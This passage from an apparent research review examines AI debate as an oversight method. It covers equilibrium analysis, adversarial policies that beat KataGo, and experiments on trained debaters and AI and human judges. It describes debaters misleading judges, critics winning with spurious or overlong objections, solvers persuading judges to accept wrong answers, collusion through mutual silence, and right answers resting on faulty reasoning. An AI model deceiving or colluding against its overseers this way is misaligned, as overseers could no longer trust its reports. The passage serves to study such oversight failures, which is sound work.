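Suppose 62 of the 90 papers support the claim. Alice correctly labels 60 of them as supportive and falsely labels the other two as unsupportive, perhaps because she wants the judge to ignore them. Her answer is still right, and the sensitivity is still 4. Bob gives zero weight to every paper labeled "unsupportive", because correcting a mistake there could only strengthen her case. He therefore never checks the two false labels, and Alice wins every time.

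If Bob can ignore the formula and pick any paper, this strategy no longer ties with honesty, because a Bob who picks one of the two mislabeled papers has some chance of winning. An honest Alice wins against every Bob, so Alice's equilibrium strategy must too, which means every label she might have to defend must be true. Alice's steps must all be correct in the simplest version of doubly-efficient debate for the same reason. Some false labels survive in equilibrium if a program picks the papers by formula, but none survive if Bob picks them and an honest Alice has an argument that meets the sensitivity limit.

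When Alice has no such argument, honesty can be strictly worse for her. Suppose 46 of the 90 papers support the claim, just enough for a majority. If she labels them all correctly, the sensitivity is 46 and she loses immediately. But if she falsely labels another 14 as supportive, she meets the limit of 4. If the human judges the next paper directly, Bob catches her with probability 14/60, or about 23%, so she wins more than three-quarters of single debates by exaggerating the evidence for a true answer. Repeated runs would usually expose her, but she would still do no worse than if she had been honest.

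Bob's strategy is "dominant" only in a looser sense. Choosing a label at random guarantees him a minimum chance of winning against any dishonest Alice, but if he knows which label is false, he can do better by choosing it. With enough runs, the difference almost disappears because the prescribed strategy already wins nearly every time.

When Alice is honest, Bob loses whatever he does, but the protocol gives him little opportunity to lie. He makes no claim when he picks a paper, and a program can check any objection that the argument is too sensitive. If the protocol also let Bob add comments, nothing would stop him from making false ones.

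### Comparing the theorems

For some tasks, correct verdicts don't require a second debater. Classical results show that a single untrusted prover can convince a weak verifier of a very complex claim, but they don't carry over directly to computations that rely on black-box human judgments. Competition between debaters is one way around this, and *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) presents another. It assumes that the computation is robust, meaning its result stays the same if a small fraction of the human answers change. The verifier can then spot-check the answers. In the paper's most efficient protocol for robust computations, the number of checks is proportional to one divided by that fraction.

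With only one AI system, nobody has a reason to make false accusations, but the prover might get away with misreporting a few of the human answers. The protocol tolerates this because that few changes couldn't affect the result. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer.

All five theorems in this table guarantee outcomes. The last column lists dishonest behavior that can survive anyway.

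| Protocol | Main assumptions | Kind of equilibrium or strategy | What the theorem guarantees | Dishonesty that can survive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PSPACE game (2018) | Unlimited computing power, judge makes no mistakes | Every Nash equilibrium | Right verdict on each question | False accusations by the loser |
| Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | Debaters can write out the whole argument | An honest strategy that beats every opponent | Right verdict on each question, with high probability after repeated runs if judgments vary | Anything the loser says; small misstatements by the winner if judgments vary |
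| Prover-estimator debate (2025, corrected 2026) | Stable arguments, and Alice can answer every subclaim | Every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice leading | More than 1 − 5ε of answers right on average | False complaints by Alice; estimates that hide what Bob knows |
| Sensitivity protocol (October 2026) | Arguments with sensitivity of at most ρ, and Alice can answer every subclaim | Weakly dominant for Alice, nearly dominant for Bob after repeated runs | Right verdict on each question, with high probability after repeated runs | False labels that Bob's formula never checks |
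| Single prover (July 2026) | Robust computation | No opponent | Verifier accepts true claims from an honest prover and rejects false ones with high probability | A few misreported human answers |

The best theorem depends on what a developer wants. For correct verdicts on the widest range of questions, the PSPACE game is best if we ignore the computing power it needs. The judge's time need not be an obstacle, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved in 2026 that, for any problem this kind of debate can settle, the number of bits the judge reads can grow only logarithmically with the question's length.

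For debaters with realistic limits, the best protocol depends on the argument. A 50-step proof fails if any step is wrong, so its sensitivity is 50 and the sensitivity protocol would probably reject it. Doubly-efficient debate can handle it, since 50 steps are easy to write out. When a conclusion rests on thousands of studies, writing out the full argument may be impossible, so the sensitivity protocol has the advantage. The sensitivity protocol also improves on prover-estimator debate for the same class of arguments, because its guarantee covers each question separately.

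The ranking changes if the winner's statements must also be true. The simplest version of doubly-efficient debate comes first, because a single wrong step is enough to lose. The sensitivity protocol is close behind if Bob can choose what to check, but drops if a formula determines his checks. The single-prover protocol also drops, because it can tolerate a few false answers. Prover-estimator debate comes last, because Alice can make false complaints without penalty and Bob can hide what he knows.

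None of the theorems guarantees that both debaters will be honest in every situation, and none shows that training will find the winning strategies. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who don't know in advance how the judge will rule and have to learn from the verdicts. In some cases, debaters who oppose each other never learn the right answers, while debaters who cooperate learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

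Wrong verdicts can make learning much harder, even for debaters who cooperate. In ordinary online learning, if 1% of the feedback is wrong, a good learner's error rate eventually approaches 1%. Lechner and colleagues prove that debate has no such general guarantee. For any number D above 1, they construct a problem in which the best deterministic learner makes D mistakes if the judge is always right. If the judge is wrong k times, every learner's mistakes grow at least in proportion to D × k.

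## What happens when debaters and judges play imperfectly

The main debate theorems assume optimal or nearly optimal play. Real debaters make mistakes, and a mistake takes the debate off the equilibrium path, where an equilibrium may allow the other debater to respond badly. Judges also make mistakes, which a debater can learn to exploit.

### How Bob's incentive fades

In the museum game, Alice can correctly say that ticket sales rose or wrongly say that they didn't. Suppose she gives the wrong answer in a share e of debates. Every verdict is still right if Bob refutes her wrong answers, but a share e of the verdicts is wrong if he agrees with them. When Alice never made mistakes, either strategy for Bob could be part of an equilibrium.

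Alice's mistakes give Bob a reason to refute her rather than agree. He gets −1 whatever he says when she is right, but when she is wrong, he gets 1 for refuting her and −1 for agreeing. If she is wrong with probability e, refuting therefore earns him 2e more per debate on average than agreeing.

| Alice's error rate | Bob's average gain from refuting | Wrong verdicts if Bob agrees instead |
| --- | --- | --- |
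| 5% | 0.1 | 50 in 1,000 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 10 in 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.002 | 1 in 1,000 |

As Alice improves, Bob gains less from learning to refute her. If she answers wrongly 0.1% of the time, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 training debates contain no wrong answer, in which case Bob gets no practice.

The verdicts themselves hold up well near equilibrium. Let r be the probability that Bob refutes a wrong answer. Alice loses only when she is wrong and Bob refutes her, so her average payoff is 1 − 2er, and she could gain 2er by always being right. Bob could gain 2e(1 − r) by always refuting. If neither player could gain more than α by switching, then

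2er ≤ α and 2e(1 − r) ≤ α

Adding the two inequalities gives e ≤ α, so at most a share α of Alice's answers are wrong. The second inequality also limits the share of wrong verdicts, e(1 − r), to α/2.

But neither inequality puts a useful limit on r when e is small. If Alice is wrong once in 1,000 debates and Bob never refutes her, neither player could gain more than 0.002. By the usual standards of training, they are very close to equilibrium, even though Bob would agree with every wrong answer.

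This matters if Alice's error rate later rises. Suppose the museum starts asking harder questions, and Alice is wrong 5% of the time. If Bob hasn't been retrained, the share of wrong verdicts rises from 0.1% to 5%, whereas a Bob who had learned to refute would have caught all of Alice's errors.

The judge's mistakes can also give Bob a reason to lie. Suppose the judge misreads an irrelevant page as a disproof 1% of the time. Bob then gains about 0.02 per debate by attacking right answers. If Alice is wrong 0.1% of the time, he gains only a tenth as much from refuting her wrong answers. Training would therefore push Bob harder towards exploiting the judge's mistakes than towards catching Alice's.

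Irving and colleagues wrote in 2018 that no practical system can play optimally, so what matters is approximately optimal play. They hoped that debaters near equilibrium would sometimes miss arguments but would not intentionally mislead the judge, though they called this hope "far from a solid argument". The museum game is a counterexample, because Alice's misleading argument about May leaves her no worse off, either in equilibrium or near it.

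Irving and colleagues also distinguished two ways debate could be safe. The debaters might stay honest throughout training, or debate might work well enough to correct even a sudden, large change in one debater's behavior. They warned that if safety depends only on the debaters staying honest, it probably won't survive a large disturbance. The museum is in this position if Bob has forgotten how to refute claims.

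One response is to plant wrong answers in Bob's training debates. If the trainer replaces Alice's answer with a wrong one 5% of the time, Bob's gain from refuting goes back up to about 0.1, however good Alice is. Researchers have tried something similar in Go, with mixed results.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to bad players

Go is useful for studying imperfect play because the rules decide who wins, so there is no judge to make mistakes. Programs also learn Go by playing against copies of themselves (self-play), which is how Irving and colleagues proposed to train debaters.

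In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an opponent against a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo itself. The opponent won 97% of games against a version of KataGo much stronger than the best human players, but it played Go badly enough that human amateurs could beat it.

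The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%. Often it detects the danger only one move before the capture, when it is too late. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

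Before each move, KataGo searches through possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches. More search helps it against the attacker, but even with 10 million visits per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, it lost 72% of its games.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games, initially 0.08%, from positions where the attack was already under way. This worked against the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against a later version with only 32 visits per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against the same version with 4,096 visits.

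Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense again after more training, along with two others. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds. In the other, they trained a new program that used a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, to see whether KataGo's network design made it vulnerable.

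| Program | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, 2022, no defense | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on attack positions | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more attack positions | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Final attacker from the same process | 65,536 | 42% |
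| Defender after nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses had some effect. The separately trained attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Each defender in the nine-round process also learned to beat the previous attacker more than 95% of the time. But the researchers found a new attack each time, usually another version of the ring. To a human player, these versions look much alike and are about equally easy to stop.

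This suggests that planting wrong answers in debate would teach Bob to catch the kinds of mistakes the trainer plants, but not necessarily others. Finding new kinds may also take most of the computing power. In the nine-round process, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defenders.

Since changing the network design didn't help, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. A program that only plays opponents that share its habits may never reach the positions where those habits fail. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents. Debate has the same weakness if one model plays both sides, because Alice may never make the mistakes that Bob can't catch.

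KataGo's failure is more serious than Bob's in one respect. Bob can agree with wrong answers and still be playing an equilibrium strategy, because the value of the museum game to him is −1 and he can't do worse. KataGo lost to a weak player from winning positions, so it wasn't playing an equilibrium strategy. Years of self-play and public use had not revealed this, which is a reason to doubt that a trained debater is near equilibrium just because it does well against itself.

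The attackers could practice against KataGo after it had stopped learning. A debater may not have that advantage, because in debate training Bob can keep adapting to Alice. But developers often freeze a model when they release it, and attackers can then practice against it in the same way.

### Can training find good debate strategies?

Guan and Hou tried to train language models in prover-estimator debate, where Alice splits a claim into subclaims and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true. Their models answered multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. Alice opened by claiming that a particular option was right. A more capable model, GPT-5 mini or Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge.

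Alice and Bob both started as copies of Llama 3.2, a small language model with 1 billion parameters. After each batch of debates, the researchers trained Bob to reduce his **Brier score**, the squared difference between his probability and the truth. If he gives a true subclaim a 70% chance, his penalty is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. They trained Alice with reinforcement learning, updating her once for every five updates to Bob. She earned rewards for finding subclaims that Bob had misjudged and for splits that led to right answers.

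Neither Alice nor Bob learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed near 60%, and Alice's average reward stayed mostly below zero. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did little better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and Bob gave almost everything a probability near 50%.

In their abstract, Guan and Hou describe this as convergence to "degenerate strategies" that exploit the estimator's weaknesses or convey no information. Bob's habit of answering "about 50%" fits the second description. The evidence that Alice learned to exploit him is much weaker. Her measured distance from the original model's behavior stayed almost flat throughout training, so she had not converged to a new strategy of any kind. Guan and Hou conclude that a frozen Alice would probably have done about as well.

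The experiment therefore doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only approximate equilibria, because these models probably never got near one. The theorem also requires stable arguments, and subclaims that drift away from the original claim don't form an argument. Finally, the theorem assumes that Bob gains exactly what Alice loses, whereas the researchers trained Bob directly on the stronger model's labels for the subclaims.

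Guan and Hou agree that they have not refuted the theory, and blame their results on a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn. They argue that the problem is structural and not just one of scale. But they also list small models, short debates and limited computing power among their limitations, and training the largest model for 120 steps took four days. These limitations make it hard to tell whether the incentives are flawed or the models just can't do the task yet. It would help to train Bob alone on clean subclaims until his estimates are reliable, and only then let Alice learn against him, as Guan and Hou propose to do next.

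A larger experiment with a simpler protocol shows that training with a critic can work. When Kenton and colleagues trained their mathematics solver without a critic, it learned to persuade the judge to accept wrong solutions, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and the solver kept its accuracy.

At its best, the solver trained by debate got 74.7% of new problems right, compared with 72.6% without the critic. A solver trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The gain at the peak is small, but avoiding the later decline matters more in practice, because a developer who can't check the answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

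This is good evidence that debate training can improve answers, but it does not show what happens when the critic rarely sees a mistake. Even at its best, the solver was wrong about a quarter of the time, so the critic had many mistakes to find. On the museum game's scale of −1 to 1, an error rate of 25% gives Bob an average gain of 0.5 from refuting, 250 times the gain at an error rate of 0.1%.

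### Judges who stop checking

Even if the debaters play well, a right verdict may depend on the judge checking what they say. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, 2026) measured both the verdicts and the judge's checking. They used programming problems and visual logic puzzles whose answers a computer could check. A stronger model proposed an answer, and a critic, played by the same model, agreed or disagreed. A weaker judge then decided whether the answer was correct. They compared this with **consultancy**, in which the proposer argues for its answer without a critic.

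The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right answers and recognizing wrong ones. If 70% of answers are right, a judge who approves everything scores 70% on accuracy but only 41% on macro-F1. For each pair of models, the table shows how much debate changed this score and how often the judge had done its own checking when it reached a correct verdict.

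| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

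Debate clearly helped the first three pairs, although the first pair's gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong answers, which is especially valuable in training because approving a wrong answer rewards the model for bad reasoning.

The fourth pair is the most interesting example of the difference between outcomes and behavior. Adding a critic barely changed its score, but the judge largely stopped checking and treated the critic's opinion as testimony to summarize instead of a claim to test. The verdicts remained similarly accurate because the critic was about as good as the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

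The figures for checking on code are rough because they come from samples of about 20 transcripts for each type of verdict, but a fall from 82% to 31% is large. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checks what the critic says. But they based this rule on only five pairs of models. In each pair, either both conditions held or neither did, so we can't tell how much each condition matters by itself.

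A judge who trusts the critic would be much more dangerous in training. The critics in this experiment had no particular reason to mislead anyone, because they were not trained to win and were free to agree with the proposer. When they were wrong, they had mostly approved bad answers and had seldom invented objections. But if training rewards a critic for every answer the judge rejects, the critic can easily win by inventing objections that the judge doesn't check. In the museum game, such a judge would accept Bob's word that a page disproves Alice's answer without reading the page.

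Rebuttals made almost no difference. For the three pairs that benefited from debate, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict 94–99% of the time as judges who saw the full exchange. However, Kenton and colleagues found that when they made the judge weaker, the solver learned to exploit it faster, and that adding another round of debate compensated for this. The results may differ because their debaters were learning to win, which gave the solver more reason to answer a misleading critique.

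### Human judges

Liu and colleagues had 369 people each judge one debate about a short detective story, to measure how manipulative rhetoric sways human judges. One AI debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a particular bias. Some versions were longer, some used more jargon, some contained logical fallacies, and some tried to anchor the judge on information from earlier in the debate.

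The average shift towards the side using these tricks was 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself. The tricks worked for whichever side used them, so they could help the correct side as well as the incorrect one. They are a problem for debate because they give debaters an advantage that doesn't depend on being right.

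The experiment probably overstates the effect of a typical trick. The researchers first tested the debates on six language models and showed people only those that had changed at least one model's verdict in the intended direction. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent couldn't point out the trick. Pointing it out might help, since the 30% of participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. This is only a correlation, and people who had already rejected an argument may have been more likely to call it biased.

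Judges were also right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first, but only 41% of the time when that debater spoke second. There were only four stories, and that debater spoke first in every version of two of them and second in every version of the other two. The difference, which Liu and colleagues attribute to speaking order, could therefore mean that the first two stories were easier.

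A second study from October 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had more encouraging results for human judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked judges about little-known developments in science and technology before and after a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one. About half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic passenger planes had never existed.

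Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In consultancy, where a single AI system argued for an assigned answer that could be true or false, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Part of this contrast arises because the debate group started ten points lower and had more room to improve. After the sessions, the debate group was about nine points ahead.

The same debates had mixed effects on AI judges.

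| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. The paper's title is a little misleading as a summary of these numbers, because most of the AI judges already knew the answers, so debate had fewer mistakes to correct, and all but the smallest model in the table remained far more accurate than the people. When the researchers instructed AI judges to hold true or false beliefs, so that they started near 50% accuracy, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by about ten points and GPT-4o by seven, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed. Whether an AI judge benefits from debate seems to depend a lot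 on the model.

Using several judges improved accuracy more for people than for AI systems. When Carro and colleagues combined human verdicts in a vote that gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further. Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 49.0% to 44.0% when they had to reach a consensus, because judges tended to give in to the majority whether or not it was right. Panels of seven AI judges drawn from different models did improve with discussion, from 58.3% to 64.3%.

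### Better answers with worse arguments

Most of these experiments measure answers or verdicts, and few can show whether debaters would choose to be honest. Liu and colleagues told their debaters which tricks to use, and Carro and colleagues assigned one debater a false statement to defend. These designs are reasonable ways to test a judge, but the dishonesty comes from the researchers' instructions, not from the incentives of debate.

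To learn about those incentives, researchers have to train the debaters and look at what they argue. In early versions of their experiment, Kenton and colleagues did not limit the critiques' length. The critiques grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem because the judge favored longer text. At the start of training, the solver got a little under two-thirds of the problems right. If its accuracy was similar in these early runs, most of the critic's wins were against correct solutions.

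A limit of up to 150 words stopped this, although it also left the critic less room to explain real mistakes. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach debaters to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in some way. When they prompted the model to behave as if it were misaligned, training still improved its accuracy, and more so with debate than without. That is encouraging, but a solver can become more accurate without its critic becoming more honest.

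According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues (2026) found such a split when they also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics problems with a weaker judge. The solver's answers became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues point to differences in the setup, including easier problems and less capable models, that might explain why the judge performed better in their own experiment. Wells and colleagues' training worked for anyone who wanted only the solver's answers, but it made the critic less trustworthy for later use.

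## Rules that reward honest conduct as well as right answers

A critic rewarded for winning has no reason to avoid false objections that work or carry no penalty. To get honest behavior from the rules themselves, a developer must reward honesty strictly more than every dishonest alternative, at every point where a debater can speak. The museum game shows why a tie isn't enough. Bob got −1 whether he replied honestly or dishonestly to a right answer, so either reply could be part of an equilibrium.

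Honesty is easy to reward for some statements, such as probabilities. The Brier score that Guan and Hou used does this with a squared-error penalty. Suppose Bob believes a claim has a 70% chance of being true. If he says 70%, his average penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If he says 90%, it is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. Saying r when he believes q adds (r − q)² to his average penalty, so he does best by saying what he believes.

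But the trainer then has to find out whether each claim is true. When nobody can, the other debater has to expose dishonesty, and the rules have to reward it for doing so.

### Demski's scoring rule

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, proposed a way to do this in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*.

1. One debater proposes an answer.
2. The debaters take turns replying. After each turn, the debate may end at random.
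3. The judge decides whether each reply, taken at face value, defeats the argument before it. If it does, the speaker gains 1 point and the other debater loses 2.
4. A debater can concede instead of replying, which scores 0.

Points add up over the whole debate. In Demski's example, someone finds $100 and asks what to do with it. The first AI system suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person might have to move to an apartment that bans pets, and suggests donuts for the office. This convinces the judge, so the second system gains 1 and the first loses 2. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the person's coworkers avoid donuts. This also convinces the judge, and the second system concedes, leaving both on −1.

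The proposal assumes that whenever an argument is bad, someone can explain to the judge why. The explanation is itself an argument, so if it is bad, someone can explain why.

The option to concede would be useless under ordinary zero-sum scoring. Suppose the judge picks a winner at the end, and the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1. If Bob has no honest argument left and concedes, he gets −1. If he keeps arguing and has a 5% chance of winning by confusing the judge, he gets −0.9 on average. Even with no chance of winning, he does no worse by arguing than by conceding.

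Scoring each reply separately doesn't solve this if the game is still zero-sum. Suppose a successful reply gains 1 point, being defeated costs L points, and the debate has a 10% chance of ending after each turn. If the debate continues, the opponent defeats Bob's reply with probability q, and Bob then concedes. His average gain from replying is

1 − 0.9 × q × L

Conceding immediately would earn him 0.

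| Chance that the opponent defeats the reply (q) | Bob's gain if defeat costs 1 | Bob's gain if defeat costs 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.10 | −0.80 |
| 80% | 0.28 | −0.44 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 0.82 | 0.64 |

When the penalty for defeat is 1, the game is zero-sum and replying is always better than conceding. Even a lie that the opponent would certainly expose is better for Bob than conceding, because he has a 10% chance of getting the last word. To deter that lie, the penalty has to be above 1/0.9, or about 1.11. A penalty of 2 also deters lies that the opponent sometimes misses, as long as the opponent catches more than 56% of them.

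The same threshold applies to honest replies. If Bob knows that Alice has lied, exposing her is worthwhile only if she has less than a 56% chance of talking her way out of it. Demski concludes that lying has to be more than twice as hard as telling the truth. To guarantee honesty, this would have to hold even for the easiest lie and the hardest true refutation.

### The museum game with the new scores

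Suppose the museum adopts this rule, and the judge now decides on arguments as well as answers. If Alice cites the May figures, Bob can defeat her argument by mentioning the closure, even though her answer is right. Suppose also that the debate continues 90% of the time, and that when it does, Alice refutes any false attack. The table shows the average scores.

| Alice's opening | Bob replies honestly | Bob replies dishonestly |
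| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answer, honest argument | Concedes: Alice 0, Bob 0 | Says sales fell: Alice −1.1, Bob −0.8 |
| Right answer, misleading argument | Mentions the closure: Alice −2, Bob 1 | Says sales fell: Alice −1.1, Bob −0.8 |
| Wrong answer | Shows the totals: Alice −2, Bob 1 | Agrees: Alice 0, Bob 0 |

Bob's honest reply is now strictly better in every row. The original game had 16 pure equilibria, only four of which had an honest transcript. This version has four, and all of them have an honest transcript, in which Alice argues honestly and Bob concedes.

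The four equilibria differ in how Bob would reply to the two openings that Alice never uses. An equilibrium can include a plan by Bob to agree with a wrong answer, since Alice would gain nothing by giving one. Only one of the four is subgame-perfect, and in it both players' strategies are honest at every point in the game, including points that play never reaches.

### Shah's replies

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, questioned in the comments whether debate needs this rule, arguing that honesty can already be an equilibrium of zero-sum debate. If every lie has a refutation that the debaters can find, a debater who opens honestly can always refute a dishonest attack and can't do better by lying. Demski agreed that an honest equilibrium exists but called it "extremely weak", because a second debater who faces a true answer does just as well by lying.

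Shah next argued that honesty is the only equilibrium if dishonest replies run out before the debate ends. For example, if a liar can find at most three convincing replies and the debate allows ten, the honest side always gets the last word and wins. Demski accepted this argument too.

That argument applies to the side a debater chooses to defend, but not to everything a losing debater says. In the original museum game, Bob can falsely attack a right answer in equilibrium, even though the judge never accepts such an attack. When the debaters take turns and the first is honest, Shah expected the second to "do whatever is necessary to have a chance at success", but pointed out that a developer could still use the first debater's answers. Shah expected both debaters to be honest only if they choose their answers at the same time.

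Finally, Shah argued that if every argument, true or false, has a convincing reply, no score based on the judge's reactions can make honesty the only equilibrium. Nothing in the game would distinguish honest arguments from dishonest ones, so for any honest strategy, some partly dishonest strategy would do just as well. Stricter kinds of equilibrium failed to separate Alice's two winning arguments for a similar reason.

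In that situation, Demski's rule could even make things worse. Suppose Alice gives a wrong answer and has a 60% chance of convincingly rebutting a true objection from Bob. If the debate has a 10% chance of ending after each turn, Bob would lose 0.08 points on average by objecting, so he concedes and the wrong answer stands. Under zero-sum scoring, he would have objected.

Demski later added a note to the post conceding that it gives little argument for preferring non-zero-sum scoring. If a liar can argue forever, the judge can't tell an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one under any scoring rule. Demski still hoped that lies would be harder to find than true refutations during training, even if a convincing lie always exists. Shah had claimed that Demski's assumptions imply that people could check any right answer by breaking the question into smaller ones, but accepted that this doesn't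 follow.

This exchange was mostly about whether debate needs the rule to reach right answers, and Shah made the better argument. The case for the rule is stronger if the goal is to make the losing side behave honestly. In the museum game, the judge can already reach the right verdict, and the new scores stop Bob from making false accusations that previously carried no penalty.

### The risk of collusion

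Kovařík, whom Demski quotes, argued that debate has to be zero-sum so that debaters have no shared interest in keeping quiet. Suppose pointing out a flaw would raise Bob's chance of winning by 5%, but would also create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. Bob points out the flaw if a confused judge declares a draw, but he may stay silent if a confused judge makes both debaters lose.

Demski's rule gives the two debaters a shared interest in staying silent. Each successful reply lowers their combined score by 1 point, so ten replies lower it by 10, while silence leaves it unchanged. Demski compares the game to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can gain a little by hurting the other a lot. Two copies of the same model might learn to leave each other's mistakes unchallenged.

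This wouldn't show in the transcripts, because honest debaters also concede at the first opportunity. Demski suggests basing the training reward for each statement only on the judge's reaction to it and to the next reply. That would give the debaters less reason to make deals that benefit them later, though it wouldn't help if Bob stays silent to avoid Alice's next reply.

The rule does have one advantage over zero-sum debate, which is that neither side ever needs to lie. A developer who had another way to detect lying, such as a tool that reads a model's internal states, could therefore penalize it directly. In a debate where one side has to defend a false answer, that penalty might stop training from working.

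### Conceding a point without losing the debate

Barnes and colleagues gave debaters a reason to concede some points while keeping a single winner. Under their rules at the end of 2019, each debater makes an argument and objects to parts of the other's. Each debater cedes or challenges each objection they receive. If they cede an objection, it becomes part of their own argument. The debaters then argue about one of the challenged objections, and whoever wins that exchange wins the whole debate.

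Suppose Alice cites both the yearly totals and the May figures, and Bob objects that the museum was closed for half of May 2024. If Alice challenges the objection, she could lose the debate over a point she doesn't need. It is better for her to concede it and rely on the totals. A debater whose main claim is false can't do this, so these rules encourage honesty about details more than honesty about the answer.

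Barnes and colleagues also had to deal with debaters who avoided committing themselves. In a debate about melting ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the ice had frozen unevenly. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a different question. The researchers therefore let debaters cross-examine a copy of their opponent from an earlier point in the debate and quote its answers. Different copies can't coordinate, so a debater who keeps changing the meaning of a claim is likely to give contradictory answers, and the judge only has to recognize the contradiction.

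### Rewarding steps or results

Trainers face a similar choice when a model works alone. They can reward the final result (**outcome supervision**) or the individual steps (**process supervision**). *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, by Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), compared the two on grade-school math problems. It measured how often the final answer was wrong and, when it was right, how often people found a mistake in the reasoning.

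| Training | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning behind right answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewards for right answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, then a reward model that learned from labeled steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |
| Imitation, then a reward model that learned from final answers | 12.7% | 3.4% |

The first two methods gave similar answers but very different reasoning. In one solution, the model calculated that someone uses six face masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", and still reached the correct answer of 12 masks every two days. The figures for reasoning are rough because they come from 200 problems per model and the human raters often disagreed.

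The last row is surprising because that reward model was not trained on any labels for individual steps. Uesato and colleagues found that its judgments agreed with the step labels 85% of the time, but with the labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognizing a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this may not carry over to other subjects. A wrong step in mathematics usually leads to a wrong answer, whereas manipulating a user may well raise the user's rating.

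By 2026, models trained only on results could match the accuracy of models also trained on steps, but they reasoned much worse. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on a single set of mathematics problems.

| Training | Right answers | Correct arithmetic steps | Answer matches the reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation only | 44.6% | 63.8% | 82.1% |
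| Imitation, then rewards for answers | 76.0% | 65.8% | 62.1% |
| Imitation, then rewards for answers and steps | 76.3% | 90.5% | 88.9% |

These figures show that training on answers alone slightly improved the arithmetic, although the paper's abstract says it made the arithmetic worse. The training clearly damaged consistency, and the effect was larger in chess. One model trained only on its moves found the best move 54.1% of the time, but in nearly 70% of positions it chose a move that its analysis had not rated highest. With rewards for each claim in the analysis, it found the best move 54.5% of the time and almost always followed its analysis.

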